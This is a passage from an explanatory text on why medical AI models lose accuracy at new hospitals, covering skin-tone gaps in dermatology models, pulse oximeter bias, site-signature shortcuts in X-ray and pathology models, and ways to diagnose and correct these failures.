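Ancestry can affect a model's accuracy through particular genes. For example, many people with West African ancestry carry two copies of the Duffy-null gene variant and have fewer neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) in their blood without being ill. A model that learned the normal range mainly from Europeans may treat their healthy count as a sign of disease.

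A model can adjust for such differences if its inputs capture them and it was trained on enough examples. Nearly every record includes age, but breast density, kidney function and Duffy status may be missing. When they are, two patients with the same recorded data can have different risks.

### Skin colour or skin disease?

Skin color in photographs is the most studied visible difference between populations. Inflamed skin that looks red on a pale person may look brown or purple on a dark-skinned person, and a dark mole stands out less on dark skin. Melanoma in people with dark skin also occurs more often on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, which training images seldom show.

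*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of a study published in 2022, tested leading models on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a new collection of 656 photographs with biopsy results, in three groups by skin type. The models' AUCs were 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their original tests. They performed worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases, and special training methods did not remove these gaps unless the training data were diverse.

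The 29% to 40% drop doesn't measure the effect of skin colour, because the original test sets contained easier cases than DDI. All the DDI lesions had been biopsied, so even the harmless ones had probably looked suspicious to a doctor. The comparison between skin types within DDI is more informative, because the diagnoses were broadly matched.

Later research has tried to separate the effect of skin colour from that of the mix of diseases. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) took a Google model trained on 41,290 cases and tested it on 2,500 Stanford Health Care cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's first three guesses included the correct condition in 82.6% of held-out cases from the original sources, but in 73.6% of Stanford cases photographed by clinicians and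 70.7% of those photographed by patients.

The Stanford cases included more skin infections and less acne, eczema and psoriasis than the training data. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the Stanford cases to match the training mix, accuracy rose to 83.6% and 79.1%, which closed the gap for clinicians' photographs. But resampling the original cases to match Stanford's mix lowered accuracy only from 82.6% to 78.9%, which explains less than half of the gap. The mix of conditions matters, but the study doesn't establish that it is the whole cause.

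Age, sex and skin type had no statistically significant association with the model's errors. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between skin types, because only 63 of the patients with a recorded skin type had one of the two darkest types.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, made the same comparison with public data and a more extreme change of disease. They trained a network on skin-cancer images and compared it with two dermatology foundation models (DermLIP and MONET) and a general one (DINOv3), fitting a simple classifier to each model's embeddings. They measured the effect of skin tone with DDI and the effect of unfamiliar diseases with SCIN, a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions. The figures are balanced accuracies.

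| Model | Skin cancer images | SCIN | Gap between skin-type groups in DDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer network | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. Performance fell from 0.62 to 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from guessing among SCIN's seven categories. The network's embeddings hardly grouped the unfamiliar conditions, so its lack of names for them wasn't the only problem.

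The comparison is rough. The cancer images came mostly from dermatoscopes, which magnify and light the skin, while SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so the datasets differ in camera as well as disease. The skin-tone figure comes from a different and simpler task, classifying lesions as benign or malignant. It also rests on only 55 to 77 test images per skin type. A rough calculation that assumes a quarter of the lesions are malignant suggests that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12 between the best and worst of three groups. The worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another, as one would expect if much of the gap were noise. DDI is too small to show whether these models have a moderate bias.

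Larger summaries do find a difference. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, puts the AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Tests of models that combine images and language point in both directions:

- ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate at diagnosing melanoma on darker skin in a test with 324 biopsy-confirmed images, according to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*.
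- SkinGPT-4's diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), where a dermatologist judged the answers.
- MedGemma 1.5 did worst on the darkest skin type, with an accuracy of 28.1%, while the newer SkinGPT-R1 did worst on the lightest, with 41.4%, as *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports.

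The measure of skin colour adds to the uncertainty. Most of these studies use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* notes that the scale was designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, not how dark it is.

Unfamiliar diseases and realistic cases seem to reduce models' accuracy more than skin colour does. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on more realistic images, and diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) finds that newer models also do markedly worse on real consultations than on public benchmarks. Dermatologists who reviewed the errors attributed most of them to missed or misread visual features, not faulty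 reasoning. These results are no reason to stop testing by skin colour, because an average over all patients can still hide a serious problem for a small group, as in the chest drain example.

### When a sensor works less well on some people

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Models for intensive care and sepsis often use its readings as inputs. The same device is more accurate on some people than on others, so its errors depend on both the technology and the patient population.

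The clip sends out red and infrared light. Blood without oxygen absorbs more red light, and blood with oxygen absorbs more infrared. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, so part of the signal pulses while the part from skin and bone stays steady. The device calculates

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R into a saturation using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to measurements on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25 × R.

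In theory, skin pigment cancels out, because it weakens the pulsing and the steady light by the same proportion. But the red lamp emits a range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so skin tone slightly changes which wavelengths reach the blood. Dark skin also leaves the detector with a weaker signal. Researchers still debate how much each effect contributes. Even a small error in R matters. If the true saturation is 88%, R should be 0.88, and a device that measures 0.76 will show a reassuring 91%.

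Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%:

| | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Many US hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

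In Michigan, pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The same reading therefore carries a different risk at hospitals with different patient populations. If the Michigan rates applied everywhere, 4.4% of readings between 92% and 96% would miss dangerously low oxygen at a hospital where 10% of the patients were Black and the rest White, compared with 8.5% at a hospital where 60% were Black. A model trained at the first hospital would underestimate the risk at the second, even though both used the same oximeters.

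Pulse oximeter errors also affect treatment. In a study of Covid-19 patients, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found low oxygen that the device had missed in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients, and doctors were slower to recognise that Black patients qualified for treatment. If a model were trained on those doctors' decisions, the error would affect both its input readings and its labels.

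The US Food and Drug Administration warned about the problem in 2021. Its earlier guidance had allowed manufacturers to test an oximeter on as few as ten people, including two with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that recommends larger studies across the full range of skin tones, with skin tone measured directly. Better devices will not correct the readings already in hospital records, and developers will continue to train models on them for years.

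Sjoding and colleagues grouped patients by recorded race because the records did not include skin colour. Subtracting a few points from every Black patient's oximeter reading would therefore be a poor correction. The readings were not misleading for most Black patients, and the adjustment would miss dark-skinned people whom the hospital recorded as another race.

### Biology, access to care and race

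Differences between groups of patients can come from their bodies or from the care they receive, and the data often look the same either way. Suppose one group of cancer patients has larger tumours on their scans than another. Their tumours may grow faster, or they may have waited longer for an appointment. If the longer wait is the cause, the difference will disappear when waiting times fall, and a model that treats it as a fixed property of the group will become wrong.

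Unequal access can also distort the labels. Two groups might each have a true disease prevalence of 10%, but doctors might find every case in one group and only half in the other, because fewer people there can afford a specialist. The recorded prevalence in the second group would then be 5%, since hospital records include only diagnosed cases. A developer who corrects the model's odds using that figure instead of the true prevalence will roughly halve the odds for everyone in the group, which helps keep the missed patients undiagnosed.

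Race is a poor proxy for biology because it groups together people with very different bodies. Many Black people are not Duffy-null and some people from the Middle East are, but a blood test can show who is. Race is also a poor proxy for access to care, which depends on insurance, income, distance and language. It correlates with these factors more closely in some places than in others. If a model learns to use race as a proxy for insurance in an American city, that proxy will be useless in a country where everybody is insured.

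Hospitals still need to record race or ethnicity to find out whether a model fails some groups more than others. But once they find a gap, the next step is to measure what might explain it, such as skin colour, kidney function or the delay before diagnosis.

### Does fairness carry over to a new hospital?

Developers can train a model to have similar error rates for different groups, but equal rates at one hospital don't guarantee equal rates at another. The earlier model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If half of the cases are severe among both men and women, its sensitivity is 77.5% for each. At another hospital, men might see a doctor later, so that 80% of their cases are severe, compared with 20% of women's. The sensitivity would then be 88% for men and 67% for women, even though the model hasn't changed.

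In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models mainly on chest X-rays from six public collections. Models whose embeddings contained more information about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Methods that discouraged models from using this information reduced the differences on patients from the original source, often with little loss of overall performance. The improvement frequently did not hold on data from other sources.

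They also compared ways to choose a model for use elsewhere. On average, models whose embeddings contained the least demographic information stayed fairer than those with the smallest difference between groups at the original site. This rule is useful when developers have no data from the new hospital, but it is only a tendency, so the hospital still has to check the error rates for its own patients.

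Another approach is to add data for under-represented groups. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* does this with artificial images. It tests which methods cope best as skin photographs are deliberately skewed further by sex, skin tone or age. A generative model can produce extra images of, say, older patients, but it can only vary what it has learned from real images. It is therefore unlikely to help when a disease looks different in people missing from those images.

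### Arithmetic or new data

What a hospital can correct by calculation depends on what it knows and on what the model has already learned:

| What differs at the new hospital | What can correct it |
| --- | --- |
| The disease is more or less common but looks the same | The odds correction, with an estimate of prevalence |
| Known subtypes occur in different proportions | The same correction for each subtype, if the model can distinguish them |
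| A subtype or disease is missing from the training data | New labelled cases |
| The disease looks different in these patients | New labelled cases |
| A sensor is less accurate on some patients | A better sensor, or paired measurements with a more accurate one |
| Doctors miss more cases in one group | Independent diagnoses for a sample of that group |

Rikhye and colleagues measured how much each kind of correction improved accuracy. Adjusting the model's scores to Stanford's mix of conditions raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for clinicians' photographs and 8 for patients' photographs. The adjustment could improve accuracy here, unlike in the two-hospital example, because it changed the order of the possible diagnoses for each patient. Retraining the model on the original images, resampled to Stanford's mix, added a little more. Adding Stanford cases of the conditions that were rare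 in training raised accuracy by about 13 points.

The score adjustment was fitted on a fifth of the Stanford cases, using their diagnoses, although the paper describes it as using only information about the mix of conditions. A hospital that knew only how common each condition was might therefore gain less.

Retraining only the model's last layer on the new cases required little computing and worked about as well as retraining the whole model. In experiments by Kunwor and colleagues, ten labelled examples per category were enough for the two dermatology models to match or exceed their performance with the full training set. The network trained only on cancer gained nothing from either set, with balanced accuracies of 0.19 and 0.21, so a small local sample helps only if the model's embeddings already distinguish the diseases.

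Even ten examples can be hard to find. A clinic would have to see about 5,000 patients to collect ten cases of a condition that affects one in 500 of them, and more if its doctors tend to miss it.

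## When a model learns to recognise the hospital

Technological, institutional and population differences can together cause a failure that none would cause alone. A hospital's equipment and routines leave traces in its data, forming a site signature that a model can use to identify where an image or record came from. If disease rates also differ between hospitals, the signature predicts the diagnosis. A model trained on the pooled data may then use the signature as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

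### What the hospital alone can predict

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 30% of A's and 2% of B's show pneumonia. A model ignores the lungs and gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. Its AUC depends on the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, with a tie counting as half:

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Order of the scores |
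| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Right |
| B | A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie |

AUC = (294,000 + 0.5 × 229,600) / 537,600 = 0.76

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5 and it is useless to the doctors. A held-out test set drawn from both hospitals would still give an AUC of 0.76, because it has the same imbalance.

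Real models combine the shortcut of recognising the hospital with genuine signs of disease. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital removes any gain from telling the hospitals apart, so a pooled AUC well above both separate figures is a sign that the model may be using the shortcut.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a clear early case of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the NIH's own hospital, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept a third collection, from Indiana, for testing.

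| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Mean age of patients | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| X-rays labelled pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| AUC of the model trained at NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| AUC of the model trained at Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| AUC of the model trained at both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a mixed test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the model trained at both had an AUC of 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Ranking the mixed images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Given its AUC within each hospital, the joint model could only have reached 0.931 by scoring nearly every sick patient from Mount Sinai above nearly every healthy one from NIH. Its modest performance within each hospital can't explain that separation.

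The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore reflects an inflated first figure more than poor performance in Indiana. The joint model had the highest AUC of the three models there, but with only 39 pneumonia cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Differences in technology, institutions and populations all contributed to the imbalance. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also used looser criteria, because the software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

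Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But cropping the corners wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

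A network could even distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department, without error on 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so recognising the department could help a model predict pneumonia. This kind of shortcut can therefore inflate a model's AUC even when all the data come from a single hospital.

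To test whether the imbalance was responsible, the researchers drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. In the table, the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone is calculated from the disease rates.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | Model's AUC at the same two hospitals | Model's AUC in Indiana |
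| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model performed on patients from the same hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. It may even have fallen there, although the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest figure) and overlap with the balanced model's.

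### Hip fractures and surgical ink

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem within one health system in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Their networks could use the pixels alone to identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00), the scanner brand (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The networks detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Details of the patient's care, such as the scanner and department, predicted fractures better than the image did (AUC 0.89), and adding the image did not improve the predictions.

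The researchers then changed the test set but not the fracture model. They kept the 207 fracture images and chose about 200 images without fractures from patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways.

| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
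| Also similar scanner, department and other details of care | 0.52 |

Once the scanner and the patient's circumstances no longer predicted a fracture, the model did no better than chance (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently learned which patients get fractures and where staff X-ray those patients, but little or nothing about the fractures themselves. Matching patients by age and sex, the most a typical study does, would not have revealed this.

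The model was weak, though, because it had only 572 fracture images to learn from and the researchers had shrunk every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred away the finer fractures. When they repeated the matching with a much better model by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model cropped the image to the hip joint, kept a higher resolution and had about twice as many training images. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a model that relied mainly on the scanner could hardly have reached 0.99 in the first place. Networks seem to rely on shortcuts most when the disease is hard to see in their data.

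The effect of surgical ink is easier to isolate, because researchers can add ink to a patient's skin and change nothing else. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without such marks. They gave the pictures to a network already approved as a medical device in Europe.

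| | Without ink | With ink | With ink, cropped to the mole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanomas detected | 22 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Harmless moles flagged as melanoma | 17 of 107 | 58 of 107 | 3 of 107 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms at a fixed threshold but lowered the AUC by only 0.047, so a large change was again barely visible in the AUC. Winkler and colleagues suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink marks more often than harmless moles did. Finlayson and colleagues point out that dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark moles at different rates, so the same network could behave very differently depending on who takes the picture.

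### Signatures in tissue images

Most of the recent evidence comes from pathology foundation models, whose embeddings often reflect the scanner. To measure how strongly they reflect the hospital as a whole, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index. For every image in a dataset, it looks at the k images with the most similar embeddings:

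robustness index = number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same hospital

Both counts run over all the images, and k is 50. Here is an example with one image, a breast cancer from hospital A, and only five neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cancer type | Hospital | Same type? | Same hospital? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
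| 3 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Liver | A | No | Yes |
| 5 | Breast | B | Yes | No |

Three neighbours share the cancer type and four share the hospital, so the index is 3/4 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that the embedding reflects the hospital more than the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five hospitals. They also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to predict the cancer type and the hospital. Five of the models show the range:

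| Model | Robustness index | Hospital correct | Cancer type correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |

(Virchow2's two percentages are for a shorter version of its embedding.)

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1. For every model, the hospital was easier to predict than the cancer type, although some of the small images may contain too little tissue to identify the cancer.

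Even an embedding made of random numbers would have an index of about 1 in this dataset, because cancer types and hospitals are spread over the images in the same proportions. The index therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how well the model recognises disease. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, by Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), compares the index with a second measure, of how tightly the images from each hospital cluster, and finds that the two are correlated.

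De Jong and colleagues also traced individual errors back to the hospital. They used a method that labels each image with the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could identify which neighbours had caused a mistake. For breast and colon cancer, all five hospitals supplied equal numbers of images, so if the hospital didn't matter, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital.

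*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) extends this work to 20 foundation models. It introduced PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 images from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. None of the 20 models was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

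In the most alarming example, a model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also tests whole-slide prediction, similar-case search and automatic image grouping. It concludes that embeddings of this kind can cause major diagnostic errors. More robust models and later corrections reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

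PathoROB has its own robustness index, and its values are probably not comparable with the earlier ones. Ebbert and Della Corte report values from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models and say that none reached full robustness, which suggests that the scale ends at 1. De Jong and colleagues' ratio has no upper limit. UNI's 0.88 on that ratio means that the hospital outweighs the cancer type, but 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean the opposite, so published values can't be compared without knowing which formula produced them.

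### From signature to harm

A model that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information for its diagnoses. A classifier trained to name the hospital will use any trace that helps, however faint, but those traces help a classifier find tumours only if they also predict tumours. In the balanced experiment by Zech and colleagues, the X-rays came from the same two easily recognised hospitals as before, yet the model did as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. So 99% accuracy at naming the hospital doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses a shortcut, though it is a reason to look for one.

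Nearest-neighbour methods are an exception. They compare whole embeddings, including the part that reflects the hospital, so a strong hospital signature can cause errors even when every hospital has the same disease rate. Such errors occurred for breast and colon cancer. This matters for software that searches an archive for similar cases. A trained classifier can give the hospital's part of the embedding little weight. However, De Jong and colleagues found that images which the neighbour method misclassified because of the hospital were also more often misclassified by a trained classifier (logistic regression). They take this as a sign that the hospital affects both methods, but some images may be hard for any method.

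Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested trained classifiers directly. They used six foundation models and four yes-or-no tasks on skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and strengthened the association between hospital and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, in five steps. When slides are split equally between the hospitals and between the diagnoses, V is the difference between the hospitals' disease rates. It is 0 if half the slides from each hospital are malignant, 0.5 if the rates are 75% and 25%, and 1 if all the malignant slides come from one hospital. The test slides had no such association, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would score 50%.

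Accuracy fell as the association grew, and it fell substantially for most combinations of model and task. At a V of 1, the drop is largely due to the training data, which give the classifier no way to separate the disease from the hospital. The lower values are closer to what developers see in practice.

The strength of the hospital signature only partly predicted the harm. Of the six models, Kaiko's embeddings reflected the hospital most strongly, and KEEP's were among those that reflected it least. The table gives their balanced accuracy, averaged over the whole range of V, for one of the two methods that Carretero and colleagues used to combine image patches into a slide-level prediction.

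| Task | KEEP | Kaiko |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of breast cancer | 86% | 62% |
| Type of lung cancer | 83% | 63% |
| Malignant or benign skin tumour | 82% | 83% |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 55% | 62% |

KEEP did far better on two tasks and no better on the other two. These averages reflect both resistance to the shortcut and ability at the task, so KEEP's poor result on lymph nodes may have little to do with hospitals. But they show that a hospital can't choose a model by its robustness index alone and has to test it on the diagnosis it cares about.

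### Removing the signature

Developers can try to delete the hospital from the embedding. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, does this with adversarial training, which sets two parts of a network against each other. The foundation model stays fixed, and a small added network transforms its embeddings. One classifier then predicts the cancer type from the transformed embedding, and another predicts the hospital. Both classifiers learn to be as accurate as possible, but the added network learns to help the first and hinder the second. It minimises

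cancer-type error − c × hospital error

where c sets how much removing the hospital matters. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the hospital classifier's feedback before passing it to the added network. After training, developers discard the hospital classifier.

Zhang tested 11 models on 4,029 small images of two types of breast cancer. The images came from four hospitals, and all the patients were white women aged 60 to 79, which rules out some population differences.

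| Model | Hospital correct, before | Hospital correct, after | Cancer type correct, before | Cancer type correct, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNI2-h | 79% | 19% | 92% | 92% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

Guessing among four hospitals would be right about 25% of the time, so the method removed all of the hospital classifier's advantage over guessing for UNI2-h and Virchow, and about two thirds of it for the two Phikon models. A new classifier trained on the finished embeddings might still recover some hospital information.

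Removing the hospital signature hardly changed diagnosis, but the experiment can't show whether removing it helps at new hospitals, because all the test images came from the same four hospitals. Zhang had also balanced the cancer types and hospitals, so the classifiers had little reason to use the hospital. A later conference paper, Zhang's *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the approach maintains or improves diagnosis, particularly on data from outside the training sources.

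Information about the hospital is harder to remove when disease rates differ between hospitals, which is also when a model gains most from using it as a shortcut. In the example where 30% of images from hospital A and 2% from hospital B show pneumonia, someone who could recognise pneumonia perfectly could guess the hospital from that alone, by assigning every sick patient to A and every healthy one to B. They would be right for 1,280 of the 2,000 images, or 64%. An embedding that gave no clue to the hospital would therefore have to lose some information about pneumonia. De Jong and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without bias, because patients really do differ between hospitals.

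Carretero and colleagues ran into this or a similar difficulty with ComBat. Applying it to the embeddings lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and task. The mean loss was only 0.6 percentage points, but KEEP's accuracy on breast cancer fell by 8.5 points. On lymph nodes, ComBat helped more often than it hurt. The most likely reason for the losses is the one from the dementia example, that when hospital and disease are correlated, correcting for one also removes some of the information about the other.

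### When a model may use the context

Lasko and colleagues object to calling all this cheating. They argue that radiologists also want to know who ordered the X-ray, why, and what was happening to the patient. Pathologists ask where on the body a sample came from. If a model can infer such things from its input, Lasko and colleagues see no reason why it shouldn't use them.

Recognising the hospital can make a model more accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Suppose 30% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B, and an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 30/70 to 150/70 at A, a probability of 68%, and from 2/98 to 10/98 at B, a probability of 9%. A model that ignored the hospital would give the same probability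 at both, so it would be wrong at one or both.

The model goes wrong at hospital C, which has the same X-ray machines as A but B's disease rate. It recognises the machines and gives this patient a 68% probability of pneumonia, when the correct figure is 9%. A radiologist who moved from A to C would soon notice that fewer patients were ill, but the model will keep using A's rate until somebody corrects it. Using context is therefore legitimate only where the association between the machines and the disease rate still holds. The hospital has to keep checking that it does, because a new scanner or a change in which ward uses it can suddenly break the association.

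An association that holds at every hospital can still be useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues suggest that a model that detects chest drains instead of the pneumothorax itself might do well at any hospital, since doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains. But the drain is there only because a doctor has already diagnosed the pneumothorax, so detecting the drain doesn't help anyone make the diagnosis.

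How the score is used also matters. Badgeley and colleagues think a fully automatic system can benefit from everything it finds in the image. But a doctor who combines the model's score with other knowledge may count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a fracture, and a recent fall triples the odds from 1/9 to 1/3, which raises the probability to 25%. The image shows no sign of a fracture, but the model infers from the emergency scanner that the patient probably fell, and reports 25%. The doctor, who knows about the fall, triples the odds again and arrives at 50%.

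Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with their hip X-rays. The AUC was 0.84 when they combined the image score with patient data as if the two were independent, and 0.86 when one model learned from both. Ranking was only slightly worse under the independence assumption, but the probabilities can be much further off, as the example shows. Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's details and the circumstances of care as separate inputs, so that a doctor can see how much of a prediction comes from the image and how much from everything else.

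## Finding out which difference caused a failure

An external AUC can show that a model has got worse, but not why. Suppose hospital A's model has an AUC of 0.90 at home and 0.80 at hospitals B and C. B has a different scanner, and C sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease. Three more tests would tell these cases apart:

| | Hospital B | Hospital C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC on all local patients | 0.80 | 0.80 |
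| AUC after rescanning them on A's type of scanner | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AUC on patients as severely ill as A's | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUC against labels from A's experts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repair | Harmonise the scans | Train on more early cases |

Harmonising C's scans would achieve nothing, and early cases from A's scanner wouldn't help B.

Real hospitals rarely differ in only one way. Sharafutdinov, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, used records of ventilated patients from three German hospitals and the American MIMIC database. At each site they trained a model to recognise acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, and tested it at the other three. One German model had an AUC of 0.94 on patients from its own hospital and 0.68 on the American patients, a drop of 0.26. A model trained on American patients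 reached only 0.79 on them, so about 0.15 of the drop seems to reflect a harder task and the other 0.11 the failure to transfer.

The cause of that 0.11 is unknown. Doctors may have set the ventilators differently, the American labels came from older and less specific diagnosis codes, and the official definition of the syndrome changed in 2012, when the American data end. A classifier could tell any two of the hospitals apart with an AUC of at least 0.94, which confirms that their data differed but doesn't show which difference was responsible.

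### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can isolate a cause by holding the others fixed.

| Design | What stays the same | What a difference in results shows | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the same patients or samples on two devices | Patients and labels | Effect of the device and its settings | Travel and scanner time |
| Have both sites' experts label the same cases | Patients and images | Difference in labelling | Expert time |
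| Match or reweight patients by age, severity and disease rate | Recorded patient characteristics | Everything else combined | Labelled cases from both sites, some of which have no match |

The five-scanner study scanned the same breast cancer slides on every device, and Yamashita and colleagues likewise scanned the same nine travelling volunteers at each site. They then compared how much different factors changed the strength of connections between brain regions. The typical effect was 0.041 for the scanner and its settings, 0.027 for differences between the sites' healthy volunteers, and 0.033 for depression. Among the technical causes, the direction in which the scanner encodes position mattered most, ahead of the manufacturer, the receiving coil and the scanner model. A hospital can often change this setting without buying anything.

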